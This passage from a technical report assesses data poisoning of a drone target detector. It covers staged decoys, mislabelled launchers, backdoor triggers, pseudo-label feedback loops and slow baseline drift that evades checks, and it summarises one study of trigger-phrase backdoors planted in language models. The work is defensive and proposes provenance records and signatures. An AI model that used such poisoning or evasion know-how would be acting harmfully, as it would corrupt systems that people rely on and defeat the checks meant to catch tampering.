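An adversary who only wants the detector to miss launchers has to outweigh 200 images instead of 100,000. Honest annotators label the launchers disguised as timber lorries "truck". If 50 such images get in, and the disguise is poor enough that they look much the same to the model as the 200 vetted launcher images, then by the same formula the best the model can do is give "launcher" a probability of 200/250, or 80%. A detector set to report anything above 50% will still report launchers, but one set to report only above 85%, to spare the crews false alarms, will not. The same 50 errors in a class with 20,000 vetted images would leave the probability at 99.75%.

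Counting images by class may still be too coarse. If only 20 of the 200 vetted launchers stand in snow and all 50 disguised ones do, the model's best estimate of the probability that a launcher in snow is a launcher is 20/70, or 29%. It will then miss launchers in winter but find them in summer, and an annual score for the class will understate the winter failures. Whoever estimates the damage should count images in the smallest groups that the model can tell apart and that matter in operations, such as launchers in snow, at night or seen from the side.

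Plywood decoys labeled "launcher" mainly teach the model to report decoys as launchers. They make the model miss real launchers only if it cannot tell the two apart, which seems more likely when the object is only a few dozen pixels in size than in a close-up.

With the bright tarpaulins described earlier, every label is correct. An experiment on small pictures of everyday objects gives some idea of how many images that deception would take. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested three existing methods that put a fixed pattern on correctly labelled images of one class. The methods passed 90% success only when about 70% of the class carried the pattern. By then the model's accuracy on ordinary images of that class, which the tarpaulins are meant to reduce, had dropped from 94% to around 85%, presumably because the model had begun to rely on the pattern.

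To make up 70% of the launcher class, the enemy would need 467 images of launchers with tarpaulins against the 200 without. That is over 9% of a month's batch, which would surely look suspicious for such a rare vehicle, though less so if the images came in over many months. Reaching the same share of a class with 10,000 vetted images would take more than 23,000 added images. Rare classes therefore take far fewer images to dominate, and they are often the ones a force most wants to detect.

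These estimates rest more on arithmetic than on experiments. Wenger and colleagues mention poisoning that makes a model misclassify a chosen set of ordinary inputs, but only to distinguish it from what they study, and the TNO team didn't test it. The arithmetic also counts each image as an independent example, but fifty frames from ten clips show only ten scenes, so the model may learn those scenes and little about disguised launchers in general.

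### Backdoors that needed far less poison

Researchers have planted backdoors with much less poisoned data than the TNO team used, but in every case the attacker had some advantage that an enemy with paint and plywood lacks. Each experiment is useful for estimating damage only once the attacker's advantage is clear.

Wenger and colleagues showed in 2020 that ordinary objects could work as triggers. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven items, such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers, and trained three types of face-recognition model on them. The attacker could add real photographs and change their labels, but did not control the training. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, attacks using six of the seven objects succeeded between 81% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and clean accuracy stayed at 90% or more. The seventh, a pair of earrings,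 worked much worse and also reduced clean accuracy. A control without any trigger had a 10% success rate, which is chance with ten people, so the objects were the cause here. In a small follow-up with nine kinds of object and a sticker as the trigger, poisoning 10% of the data was enough for over 90% success.

This was a physical test, with a real object in front of a real camera both in training and in use. The backdoors still worked when the researchers blurred, compressed or added noise to the test pictures, so poor drone video may not protect a model. However, the faces filled the frame, whereas a drone's camera may not resolve a small marking at combat range. The test also relied on changed labels, which in practice would require an insider or an enemy whose disguises reliably mislead annotators.

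Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested an attack that keeps the training labels correct. They collected 21,238 face images of ten volunteers with seven accessories. The attacker faintly altered the files of training pictures that did not show the trigger object. The test again used photographs of real objects. With sunglasses as the trigger, the most effective method succeeded in 85% to 99% of cases after altering 5% of the target person's images, if the alterations were strong enough to be visible on a close look. With fainter alterations, it succeeded in 0% to 97% of cases, depending on which two people were involved. On animal pictures, with a tennis ball as the trigger, the same method never succeeded in more than 36% of cases.

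Unlike a scene-only adversary, this attacker could edit stored images and knew what type of model the victim used. The study's closest match to a scene-only adversary is its "Naive" baseline, which added genuine, correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses. On four of the five pairs of people it scored 0%, even when these photographs made up 10% of the target person's images. In the running example, the enemy would put a marking on its real trucks for months and then on its launchers, hoping the detector would classify them as trucks. If the vetted set holds 10,000 trucks, about 1,100 marked trucks would have to be added to make up 10% of the class, and on this evidence the plan would probably still fail.

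The fifth pair's results are harder to interpret because the model already made the desired mistake 26% of the time before anyone added pictures with sunglasses. The Naive attack raised that to 35% with 5% of the class and 82% with 10%. Dao and colleagues think that some of the target person's ordinary photographs showed similar eyeglasses. A dataset can contain part of a backdoor by accident, and an enemy could find it by luck or by experimenting with a captured copy of the detector. A backdoor can also go off by accident, which would give a defender in the field a chance to notice it. One that used a fake beard went off about half the time when the same person wore something similar.

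Zeng and colleagues report the lowest counts of altered images in image recognition for an attacker who can edit files. They computed a faint pattern from examples of the target class and added it to 50 of 100,000 training images without changing any labels. The trained model then put 85.8% of test images carrying the pattern into the target class, and its accuracy on clean images did not change. On a dataset of celebrity faces, altering three of 12,454 images gave a 99.9% success rate. The attacker needed no pictures from the other classes in the victim's dataset.

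Fifty images in 100,000 is almost exactly the share in the running example, but the result doesn't show that 50 staged launchers are enough for a backdoor, because the pattern was computed mathematically and written into the image files. Plywood launchers can't reproduce it. The result does carry over to an intruder or an administrator who can alter stored recordings, and an annotator checking labels against pictures would find nothing wrong. The team also showed a version of the pattern on a phone screen held up to a camera, but only in a video demonstration with no measured success rate, and the poisoned training images were still digital edits.

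The same experiments give a reason not to rely on any single number. For comparison, the team also ran a much older attack that uses a simple trigger and changed labels. It succeeded 88% of the time with 25 poisoned images in the dataset of 50,000, but only 0.4% of the time with 50 poisoned images in the dataset of 100,000, even though the poisoned share was the same. The second dataset has 200 classes instead of ten and is much harder to learn, which may partly explain the difference.

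*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) reports a similar test on radio signals. The target model identifies which of 11 schemes a signal uses to encode its data. The attacker distorted some signals before transmission, so the trigger came from the transmitter's own hardware. With 5% of the signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time, while accuracy on normal signals stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model's. Two older attacks that altered the received data needed 12% and 15% of the signals poisoned for the same result.

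Despite the word "physical" in the title, all of this took place in simulation. The attacker also changed the labels of the distorted signals, which fits poorly with the paper's argument that getting into a secured dataset is often impractical, because the label file is part of the dataset. An enemy radar crew can distort its own transmissions while the other side is recording, but it can't label them "friendly radio" in the other side's library. One finding still applies to a real attack: at least in simulation, a distortion made at the source can survive a noisy channel and remain regular enough for a model to learn.

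### Whether the count or the share decides

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

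This could have been a coincidence, because large models learn more from each example and that might have offset the dilution. Fine-tuning experiments on a single model make that less likely. The team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Fine-tuning is also closer to retraining, because the owner adds new data to an existing model.

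The attacker in these experiments wrote the poisoned documents in full, including the behaviour the model was to learn. For an image detector, this would mean controlling both the picture and the label. The experiments were also entirely digital, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. So the figure of 250 isn't a safety limit for drone images. Zeng and colleagues succeeded with three images in their work on faces, while up to 291 relabelled images had almost no effect at TNO.

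The principle carries over better than the number because it follows from the arithmetic. Clean images that lack the trigger barely affect what the model learns about it. If the owner in the running example bought another 900,000 clean images, the share of poison would fall from 0.05% to 0.005%, but the protection against a backdoor would hardly improve. More vetted images of launchers would help against a targeted failure, though. With 1,000 of them instead of 200, the 50 disguised ones could pull the probability down only to 95%.

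Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text alone. The backdoor slowly weakened, but how fast depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they say they cannot yet explain the pattern.

### An estimate for the 50 launchers

| What the adversary wants | Figure that matters | Value for the 50 images | Likely effect |
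|---|---|---|---|
| A model that is worse at everything | Wrong labels as a share of all training images | 0.05% | Too small to measure |
| A model that misses launchers | Wrong labels as a share of all images that look like launchers to the model | 20%, and more in a small group such as launchers in snow | Lower confidence, and misses where the reporting threshold is high or the group is small |
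| A backdoor | Number of images with the trigger, and whether any clean image contradicts them | 50, probably with none against them | Anything from no effect to near-complete control, depending on the adversary's access |

The remaining figure, 1% of the batch, is a poor guide to what the model will learn, but it affects the chance of catching the staged images. Someone who inspects 100 random images from the batch has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 50 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but may not recognise it as staged.

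These figures assume that training gives every image the same weight. Owners often repeat images of rare classes so that the model learns to recognize them. If the training software uses each launcher image ten times as often as the others, 50 staged images labeled "launcher" have the effect of 500. The assessor therefore needs the sampling settings before calculating anything.

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to narrow down. If the adversary can alter only the scene and annotators label its objects correctly, the Naive results suggest that 50 images will usually have no effect but will occasionally work. If annotators consistently give the wrong label to vehicles with the same visible feature, the enemy in effect controls the labels without breaking into a computer system. This is closer to the attacker's position in the sunglasses experiments, although 50 images in 105,000 is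 a far lower proportion than any tested there. If an insider can rewrite image files, the owner should assume that 50 are enough.

The owner can get a better estimate of a targeted failure than published figures provide by causing one on purpose. In an isolated copy of the training set, staff relabel 10, 25, 50 and then 100 launcher images as trucks, retrain the detector each time, and count how many real launchers it still finds. They should score it on a *trusted test set*, which they collect and label themselves and never add unvetted field data to. They also need to repeat the training with the original labels, because scores vary a little from run to run even when the labels stay the same. The size of the test set limits how small a loss they can detect. With 100 launchers in it, a detector that finds 90% of launchers on average can find anywhere from about 84 to 96 by chance.

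This takes a few training runs and lets the owner estimate how many wrong labels the launcher class can tolerate. It does not produce a similar estimate for backdoors, because the owner does not know what the trigger would be.

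## Accounting for automatic labels and repeated updates

The estimate for the 50 staged launchers covered a single month and took the labels in the file as given. An owner who is short of annotators will probably have the current detector label most of the new footage and choose which frames people look at, and repeat this every month. This saves a lot of labour, but it also lets a mistake in one version affect the training data of the next, which the estimate leaves out.

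### When the detector writes the labels

A pseudo-label begins as a probability. Suppose the enemy disguises a launcher as a timber lorry, and the current detector gives "truck" a probability of 90%. The labelling software records "truck" and discards the 90%. The next training run treats the label as certain and pushes the probability towards 100%. In the earlier notation, the slope p − y is −0.1, so the wrong label adds only a small error. The right label would have given a slope of 0.9, so the owner also misses a correction nine times as strong in the other direction.

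Small shifts from each update add up when the same kind of scene recurs. Suppose the vetted set has 40 images of vehicles under netting, 30 of trucks and ten of launchers, and the detector can't tell the two apart. Its best estimate is then a 75% probability that any vehicle under netting is a truck. Each month the drones send in 20 more images of launchers under netting, and the software labels them all "truck". After six months, 150 of the 160 images are labelled "truck" and the probability has risen to 94%. If people had labelled the first month's 20 images correctly, it would have dropped to 50% immediately. Anyone monitoring this detector would see its confidence rise and its outputs agree better with the labels, because the labels are its own earlier outputs.

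Owners can keep only the pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold, such as 95%. This would filter out the pseudo-labels in the netting example, but not those for the plywood launchers if the detector assigns them 98% confidence.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can exploit pseudo-labels. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, for which the model predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, during training. Carlini chose a test image and a wrong label for it, then added a series of unlabelled images that gradually changed from a correctly labelled image of the wrong class into the test image. The model labelled the start of the series correctly and extended that label step by step to the end.

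The attack worked 67% of the time when the added images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and 91% of the time at 0.5%, averaged across three image datasets and the three best training methods of the time. In the smallest dataset, 0.1% is about 50 images. Accuracy on other images stayed normal. Carlini made only eight attempts per setting, so the averages are more reliable than the rate for any single setting.

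Two of his variations are closer to a retraining cycle. In one, he trained a model on half of the unlabelled data, gave the attacker a copy, and continued training on the other half with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned. The attack worked in eight of ten trials. An enemy could get such a copy from a captured drone. In the other variation, the attacker knew none of the labelled images. With 1% of the data poisoned, only about half the attempts produced the intended label, but every attempt made the model misclassify the picture, which would be enough for an enemy who only wants the detector to miss a launcher.

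The results apply only partly to drone footage. Most of Carlini's poisoned images were digital blends of two pictures, and his target was one exact picture. An enemy cannot know in advance exactly what image of a launcher a drone will record.

He also found that more accurate methods were easier to poison. Attacks on the three recent methods succeeded over 80% of the time, while attacks on four older ones, which were roughly 60% accurate, rarely succeeded. To check this, he trained the recent methods for fewer steps with a smaller model. Their accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, and the attacks succeeded less often. He attributes this to better methods learning more from unlabelled data, including the poison. He acknowledges that he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit the newer methods, though he thinks this unlikely.

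This finding is about training methods and is not a reason to prefer a worse detector. More labelled images raise accuracy and often made the attack harder. On one dataset, going from 40 labelled images to 4,000 cut the attack's success rate against one method from five in eight to one in eight, although it stayed at seven in eight against the most accurate method. The owner in the running example has 100,000 labelled images and 5,000 new ones a month, and so is in a far better position than the models Carlini attacked. The launcher class has only 200 labelled images, so its position is closer to that of those models.

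Backdoors can get in the same way. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, put a visible pattern in the corners of 500 unlabelled pictures of one class, 1% of the dataset, and slightly altered the pictures to make them harder to classify. The backdoor worked 94% of the time on average, compared with 83% when all the training data was correctly labelled. With the pattern alone, the averages were 74% and 33%. That version is the closest to a marking on a real vehicle, although an enemy could not place a physical marking so that it always appeared in the corners of the image. Results also varied a lot by class. Lightly altered pictures of cars and ships produced only weak backdoors, perhaps because the model could rely on those objects' distinctive features instead.

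The attack failed when Connor and Emanuele altered the pictures heavily. The model gave those pictures pseudo-labels from many different classes, so the pattern no longer predicted any particular class. They also observed that the backdoor stayed weak for much of the training, then strengthened very quickly as the pattern began to determine the pseudo-labels of the remaining poisoned pictures.

Carlini tested a defence that records how the model's guess for each unlabelled image changes during training. The guesses for his poisoned images changed together, because each depended on its neighbours in the series. When the attack had worked, this pattern separated the poisoned images perfectly from the clean ones. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of each other. Drone video consists largely of near-duplicate frames, so an owner would probably have to remove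 many of them for this defence to be useful.

### When the detector chooses what people see

The owner has good reason to send annotators the frames where the detector is least certain, or which look least like its training data, because the next version can learn most from them. An enemy can exploit this by making decoys look unusual, so that more of them enter the training set. In the earlier calculation, the owner kept a quarter of the clips showing decoys, and 50 plywood launchers led to 25 false launcher images. If a rule that favours unusual frames keeps nine-tenths of those clips, the same 50 decoys lead to 90 images (50 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 18 clips, with five images each), or 31% of a launcher class that has grown to 290.

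The rule does at least send these frames to a person, who may recognise the plywood. A problem arises when an owner combines it with pseudo-labels, so that people label the uncertain frames and the detector labels the rest. An enemy can then fill the annotators' queue with strange objects, while nobody checks a launcher that the detector confidently labels "truck". If the annotators can check 500 frames a month and 400 of those show the enemy's objects, they can check only 100 others.

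Annotators are more likely to see confident but wrong labels if they reserve some of their time for randomly chosen frames, including those with confident labels. If a month's data has 20 such errors and the annotators check a random tenth of all confident labels, they have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one of the 20, though they still have to recognise it as wrong.

### When the baseline moves

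Gradual poisoning defeats checks that compare new data with recent data. Research on it began with network anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag traffic that differs. In 2009, Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues described attackers who add slightly more junk traffic each week, so that a detector retrained weekly comes to accept it as normal. A year later, Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov analysed mathematically how far an attacker can shift what a detector treats as normal when it relies on the average of past traffic.

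Suppose the owner in the running example holds a batch for review if it has over 20% more launcher images than the previous month's batch. An enemy who stages enough decoys to raise the number by 15% a month could take the monthly count from 20 to 107 in a year without setting off the check. If the owner compared each batch with the first month's instead, the check would go off after two months. It would also go off if the enemy had brought up more real launchers.

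How far a moving baseline can shift depends on how much of the data the attacker supplies. Take a check that measures one property of each launcher image, such as the brightness of whatever stands beside the vehicle. It accepts values up to a margin r away from last month's average, c. To keep things simple, let every honest image measure 0. The enemy stages images at the very edge of what the check accepts, which is c + r. If these make up a share f of the month's launcher images, the new average is:

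c′ = f(c + r) + (1 − f) · 0

With f at 5%, the average rises to about 0.05r and stops there, because the honest images keep pulling it back. With f at 60%, the average reaches 0.6r in the first month, 0.96r in the second and 1.18r in the third. The honest images are then outside the margin, so in the fourth month the check rejects them and accepts only the staged ones.

A single drone unit sends in 5% of all images and could hardly move a baseline for the whole batch. For launchers, however, 30 of the 50 images each month are staged, which gives the 60%. The owner can prevent this by including the 200 vetted launcher images in every month's average. That cuts the staged share to 12%, and the average stops at 0.14r. However, the check also adapts more slowly to real changes in how launchers look.

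### What theory says about rare and frequent attacks

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask whether a continually trained model can still end up correct if an adversary poisons some training rounds. Continual learning means training a model on one dataset after another, usually without going back to the old ones. They study methods that fit each new dataset while penalising large changes to the previous weights. They assume a strong adversary that knows the current model and the new dataset and can tailor the poison to both.

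| Rounds the adversary poisons | Size of each change | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number, however long training goes on | Any | Any | The error still shrinks towards zero if the owner detects and discards suspicious updates |
| A constant share | Limited | Random, with no average direction | The error still shrinks towards zero |
| A constant share | Limited | A consistent shift | No guarantee with any method of this kind |
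| A constant share | Grows with the number of rounds | Any | No guarantee with any method of this kind |

The proof for a consistent shift is short. Reduce the model to a single number with one right value. Each update keeps a share c of the old error and takes in a share 1 − c of whatever error the new data contain. If the adversary shifts the data by the same amount Δ in every round, the expected error m after round t is:

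mₜ = c · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − c) · Δ

The error settles at Δ. With c at 0.8 and no error at the start, it reaches 67% of Δ after five rounds and 93% after twelve. If a more cautious owner sets c at 0.95, the error reaches 46% of Δ after twelve rounds, but the model learns real changes just as slowly. Hu and Duan explain that the method cannot distinguish a persistent shift from a legitimate change in the data.

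The adversary in this proof does not use its knowledge of the model and only has to do the same thing every time. An enemy that always disguises its launchers as timber lorries, and always fools the annotators, is in much the same position.

For rare attacks, the upper limit on the error is proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned rounds and T is the total number of rounds. Doubling the poisoned rounds quadruples the limit, and the owner then needs four times as many total rounds to bring it back down. This guarantee holds for linear regression in which the right answer never changes and the adversary alters only the labels. A target recogniser meets none of these conditions. A force that retrains monthly also gets only 12 rounds a year, so a long-run guarantee is of little use to it.

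The experiments go somewhat beyond the proofs. Hu and Duan split each of two image datasets into 100 rounds and poisoned ten at random. Their check, which compares how the last two updates changed the weights, caught all ten poisoned rounds in both datasets. In one dataset, the attack barely changed accuracy, so an owner watching only accuracy would have seen little sign of it. They also tested a method that stores some clean old examples and trains on them again. It did better than a standard penalty method when attacks were rare and worse when they were frequent.

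### One poisoned round

A much weaker attacker can still do harm. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can alter the data from only one round and has no access to the model or to any other round. The attacker applied ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, and left the labels correct.

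In one test, a model learned ten classes of small pictures in five rounds of two classes each, and every picture of one class in the third round was corrupted. After the final round, accuracy on classes from earlier rounds was 44%, compared with 62% without the attack, and accuracy on classes from later rounds was 50%, compared with 64%. When a model was trained on all ten classes together, the same corruption did not reduce accuracy on the eight classes from the other rounds. With a second continual-learning method, the attack reduced accuracy on classes from earlier rounds but not on those from later rounds.

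Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the model learned to tell the two classes apart by the corruption instead of by the objects, and that this interfered with later learning. Something similar could happen without an attack. If all of one month's launcher images come from a unit with a new thermal camera and all the truck images come from daylight cameras, the easiest difference for the model to learn is the one between thermal and daylight images.

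The attack needed nearly complete control of a class. Corrupting 80% of the pictures in the chosen classes was much less effective than corrupting all of them. This makes the attack hard for an outsider to carry out against common vehicles, but it may be easier against launchers, since a single unit may film all of them in a given month.

A test set taken from the same round did not expose the problem, because its images had the same corruption. The owner would have seen a reasonable score and released the model. Pawlak and colleagues also tested a warning method that measures how much a round changes the model. It caught 80% of the attacks that corrupted every class and 60% of those that corrupted half the classes, with overall accuracies of 92.3% and 86.2%. These accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because 92% of the test rounds were clean and a method that never raised an alarm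 would have scored 92%.

In the running example, retraining on all the vetted images together with the new batch is close to the case in which the damage stayed within the poisoned classes. If the owner saves time by updating last month's detector on the 5,000 new images alone, the situation is closer to the case in which the damage spread.

### The malware parallel

Malware detection is the closest civilian parallel because the adversary writes many of the programs that defenders use to retrain their detectors. Malware also changes quickly, so defenders must keep retraining on new data, as militaries must with drone video.

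*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) examined a defender with two models. A classifier labeled each program as malicious or harmless, and a drift detector ranked programs by how much they differed from the training data. Analysts inspected the highest-ranked programs, 500 in most of the tests, and the defender added the most unusual programs to the next training set. A malicious program therefore evaded detection only if the classifier labeled it harmless and the drift detector ranked it too low for analysts to inspect.

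The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and could not choose labels. It made a fixed set of changes, called a trigger, to the features of harmless programs. These programs then entered the training set correctly labelled as harmless. On a dataset of Windows software, 100 of them were enough for the attack to succeed 87% to 100% of the time against the classifier alone, depending on how the attacker computed the trigger.

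When the attack targeted both models together, adding more poison sometimes made it less successful. These drift detectors compress each program into a short list of numbers and must be able to reconstruct the program from that list. When the training set contained many similar poisoned programs, the detector had to spread them out to keep them distinct, which moved them away from the centre of the harmless class. Malware with the trigger then looked more unusual, so it was more likely to reach an analyst.

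This is encouraging for a force that uses a separate model to select footage, because an attacker would have to disguise a launcher so that one model classifies it as a truck and the other classifies it as ordinary. The study does not show how hard it is to get poison selected, because every program that Yang and colleagues added at retraining came from the attacker. In practice, poisoned programs would compete for selection with programs from other sources.

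### Why a drift alarm is not a poisoning alarm

The same drift detector may be a poor warning of poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, a study from October, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) trained five types of continuously updated model on traffic from internet-connected devices, poisoned the data by changing labels or adding noise, and checked whether drift alarms coincided with poisoned examples. With changed labels, no alarm did. With added noise, they report a handful of trials in which one alarm matched a poisoned example, in one case out of 24 alarms.

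These figures need caution because Nwokoye and colleagues report no matches even when they had changed every label in the training data. Any alarm on that data would have had to match, and they do not explain why none did. Perhaps the alarms came from a part of the data that they had not poisoned. The alarm counts are easier to interpret. One model set off 13 alarms with clean data and 10 with every label changed, so its owner would have learned nothing useful about the attack by counting alarms.

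A drift alarm detects changes in the data or the model's errors, but ordinary drift causes such changes without any attack. Gradual poisoning aims to keep each change too small to notice.

The 20 drone units make 240 monthly deliveries in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of these are poisoned, and that an alarm goes off for four of the ten and for a third of the 230 clean ones. An investigator would then have about 81 alarms to check, of which only four, or 5%, came from poisoned deliveries. If the owner discarded every delivery that set off an alarm and trusted the rest, it would lose much of the footage it most needs, such as the first snow of the winter, and still accept six of the ten poisoned deliveries.

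A drift alarm is still a good reason to look at the data. It shows where something changed, and an investigator then has to find out why.

### Where the parallel fails

A malware analyst who doubts a label can test the program again, because the file hasn't changed since it arrived. The laboratory can run it in isolation and watch what it does, even years later with better tools. Yang and colleagues could therefore reasonably assume that the defender labels every program correctly when it enters the training set.

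Nobody can assume this for drone footage. The file survives, but it holds only what the camera recorded, which may not be enough to tell what the object was. By the time someone doubts the label, the launcher has driven off or the plywood decoy has burned, so more annotators and better software can only help re-examine the footage. This is why an enemy can use a decoy to get false labels from honest analysts, while the malware attacker in the study had to work with correct ones.

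Malware defenders have the harder job in other respects. A criminal can produce thousands of program variants at almost no cost, whereas every decoy takes plywood, transport and people who may come under fire. Anyone can also upload files to the platforms where security companies collect samples, but a drone unit's footage has to come from a drone that was there, unless someone has stolen the unit's credentials.

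While the scene still exists, the owner of a target recogniser therefore has to save anything that could settle a later dispute. The drone's position and the readings from its other sensors are easy to save at the time, but nobody can recreate them six months later.

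## Recording where field data came from

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. An investigator who doubts a drone's image of a launcher six months after it was filmed has only the image itself and whatever the force wrote down at the time. The owner therefore has to decide what to record before filming starts.

### What to write down

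This is a possible record for one image in the running example. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry | What an investigator can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Daylight camera 417 on drone 88 | Other recordings from a faulty or stolen camera |
| Time | 7 March, 10:42, satellite clock; recording number 2,316 | Missing or repeated recordings |
| Place | Drone's position and height, camera direction, likely error | Other images of the same object |
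| Unit | Unit 14 | How much of the dataset one crew supplied |
| Software and model | Camera software 5.2; detector version 8, "launcher" at 96% | Images that a faulty version selected or labelled |
| Other sensors | Thermal clip from the same flight | Evidence of whether the object was real |
| Handling | Memory card, at headquarters on 8 March, courier's name | People who could have changed the file |
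| Labeller | Annotator C, "launcher", after seeing the detector's box | Labels that may only repeat the detector's guess |
| Later edits | Frame cropped on 10 March with export tool 3.1 | Copies of an image that turns out to be bad |
| Uses | April training set; detector version 9 | Models that learned from the image |

A month's 5,000 records, at 2 kilobytes each, take up only 10 megabytes of storage, less than a minute of video. The hard part is getting tired crews and annotators to fill in whatever the software can't.

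### Hashes and signatures

The record is of little use if someone can change it unnoticed. A *hash* is a short code that software computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of 256 binary digits from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel of a video changes about half of the digits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Recording a clip's hash when it arrives therefore lets someone compute it again later and check whether the file has changed, though not who changed it.

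This fails if the intruder can also edit the clerk's list, because anyone can compute a new hash for the altered clip. A *digital signature* solves that problem with a pair of matching numbers called keys. The camera signs the clip with a private key, which is kept secret. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to produce one.

RSA, a widely used method, works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. In this example, the public key is 3, the private key is 7 and the divisor, which is also public, is 33. If a clip's hash is 5, the camera raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. Headquarters cubes 14, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, matching the hash. If someone alters the clip so that its hash is 6, the signature still gives 5 and the check fails.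 To forge a signature for the altered clip, the intruder needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 33. Anyone can find that number by trial with a divisor this small, but not with a divisor of over 600 digits.

The US National Security Agency wrote the guidance sheet *AI Data Security* (2025) with the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The sheet recommends digital signature methods that would withstand a large quantum computer, which could break RSA.

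Headquarters also has to know that a public key belongs to camera 417. A trusted authority confirms this by signing a statement called a *certificate*. If the camera goes missing, the authority can revoke the certificate to tell everyone to stop relying on the key.

### One image from the camera to the training set

Camera 417 should sign each clip as it records, because a signature added later cannot reveal changes made before it. The camera hashes the clip together with the time, position and recording number, then signs the result. C2PA (2025), a coalition of technology and media companies, uses much the same design in its standard for *content credentials*, which are signed records of a media file's history. Each record is tied to its file by a hash, so any later change to the file invalidates the record. A camera that can't hold a whole clip in memory can hash it in parts.

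A courier takes the memory card to headquarters, where software checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has replaced the pictures or changed the recorded position by 30 km, but it passes if someone has deleted a clip or resubmitted a genuine one from last month. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) acknowledges that credentials do not protect against the removal of media from an archive. Recording numbers help the owner detect both problems. A second clip numbered 2,316 is a repeat, and a jump from 2,315 to 2,317 means that a clip is missing, possibly because someone withheld it.

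Next, an export tool takes one frame from the clip and crops it. The crop is legitimate, but its hash is different, so the camera's signature no longer matches. The tool therefore signs a new entry containing the original's hash, a description of the change and the result's hash. NSA and its partners want a new entry for every lasting change, including resizing and flipping, and want whoever revises data to sign the revision.

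An investigator can then repeat the crop on the signed original and compare the two pictures. This would expose the faint patterns that Zeng and colleagues wrote into 50 image files. Signatures are probably the best defence available against an insider who edits stored images.

The annotator signs the label together with the hash of the picture. If someone later changes "truck" to "launcher", the signature check fails. The check can't detect a label that was already wrong when the annotator signed it, but the record shows who that was, so reviewers can inspect that person's other labels.

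All these entries go into an append-only ledger, to which staff can add but in which they cannot change anything. Each entry e also contributes to a running hash:

hₖ = H(eₖ, hₖ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and k is the entry number. If an administrator rewrites entry 300 of 5,000, its hash changes and so does every hash after it. The administrator could recompute all of these hashes, so a second organisation should keep a daily copy of the latest hash. This serves the NSA sheet's aim that no single party can manipulate the data undetected.

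The training software checks the database once more before each run. NSA and its partners advise the owner to abort the training and audit the whole database if the check fails. If the check passes, the owner saves the list of 105,000 image hashes with the new model. The list records exactly which images the model was trained on and, at 32 bytes per hash, takes up about 3.4 megabytes.

### The authentic record of a staged scene

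The plywood launcher passes all these checks because camera 417 did film it at the recorded time and place, nobody altered the file, and annotator C did write "launcher". If nobody else has the device's key, a valid signature proves that the device made the recording, but not that the scene was genuine.

C2PA says its credentials show whether a record is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not whether its contents are true. A green tick next to a clip could still make an annotator less willing to doubt it. "Recorded by camera 417, unchanged since" would be a better message than "verified".

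Provenance records still help with staged scenes because they connect images that otherwise look unrelated. The 50 staged launchers in the damage estimate came from ten clips. If those clips show decoys at four sites, location records let the owner investigate four sites instead of judging 50 separate images. One more flight over each site might show whether the launchers there are real.

The best way to group images depends on the suspected problem. Grouping by place helps with decoys, since three units may film the same one. Grouping by device helps if a camera may be faulty, by annotator if someone may have misunderstood an instruction, and by time if an account may have been stolen. Grouping by place requires the object's position, not just the drone's. If a drone films from 1 km away and its recorded camera direction is off by two degrees, the object's position is off by about 35 metres.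 A rule that groups everything within 20 metres would then count one decoy as several.

Corroboration is much stronger evidence when it comes from a different kind of sensor. Suppose that four out of five objects that look like launchers in daylight video are real and the rest are decoys, so the odds that any one is real are 4 to 1. If a second daylight camera would also show a launcher for 95% of the real ones and 90% of the decoys, its agreement raises the odds only to 4.2 to 1. A thermal camera might detect a warm engine on 70% of the real launchers and 10% of the decoys, in which case detecting one raises the odds to 28 to 1.

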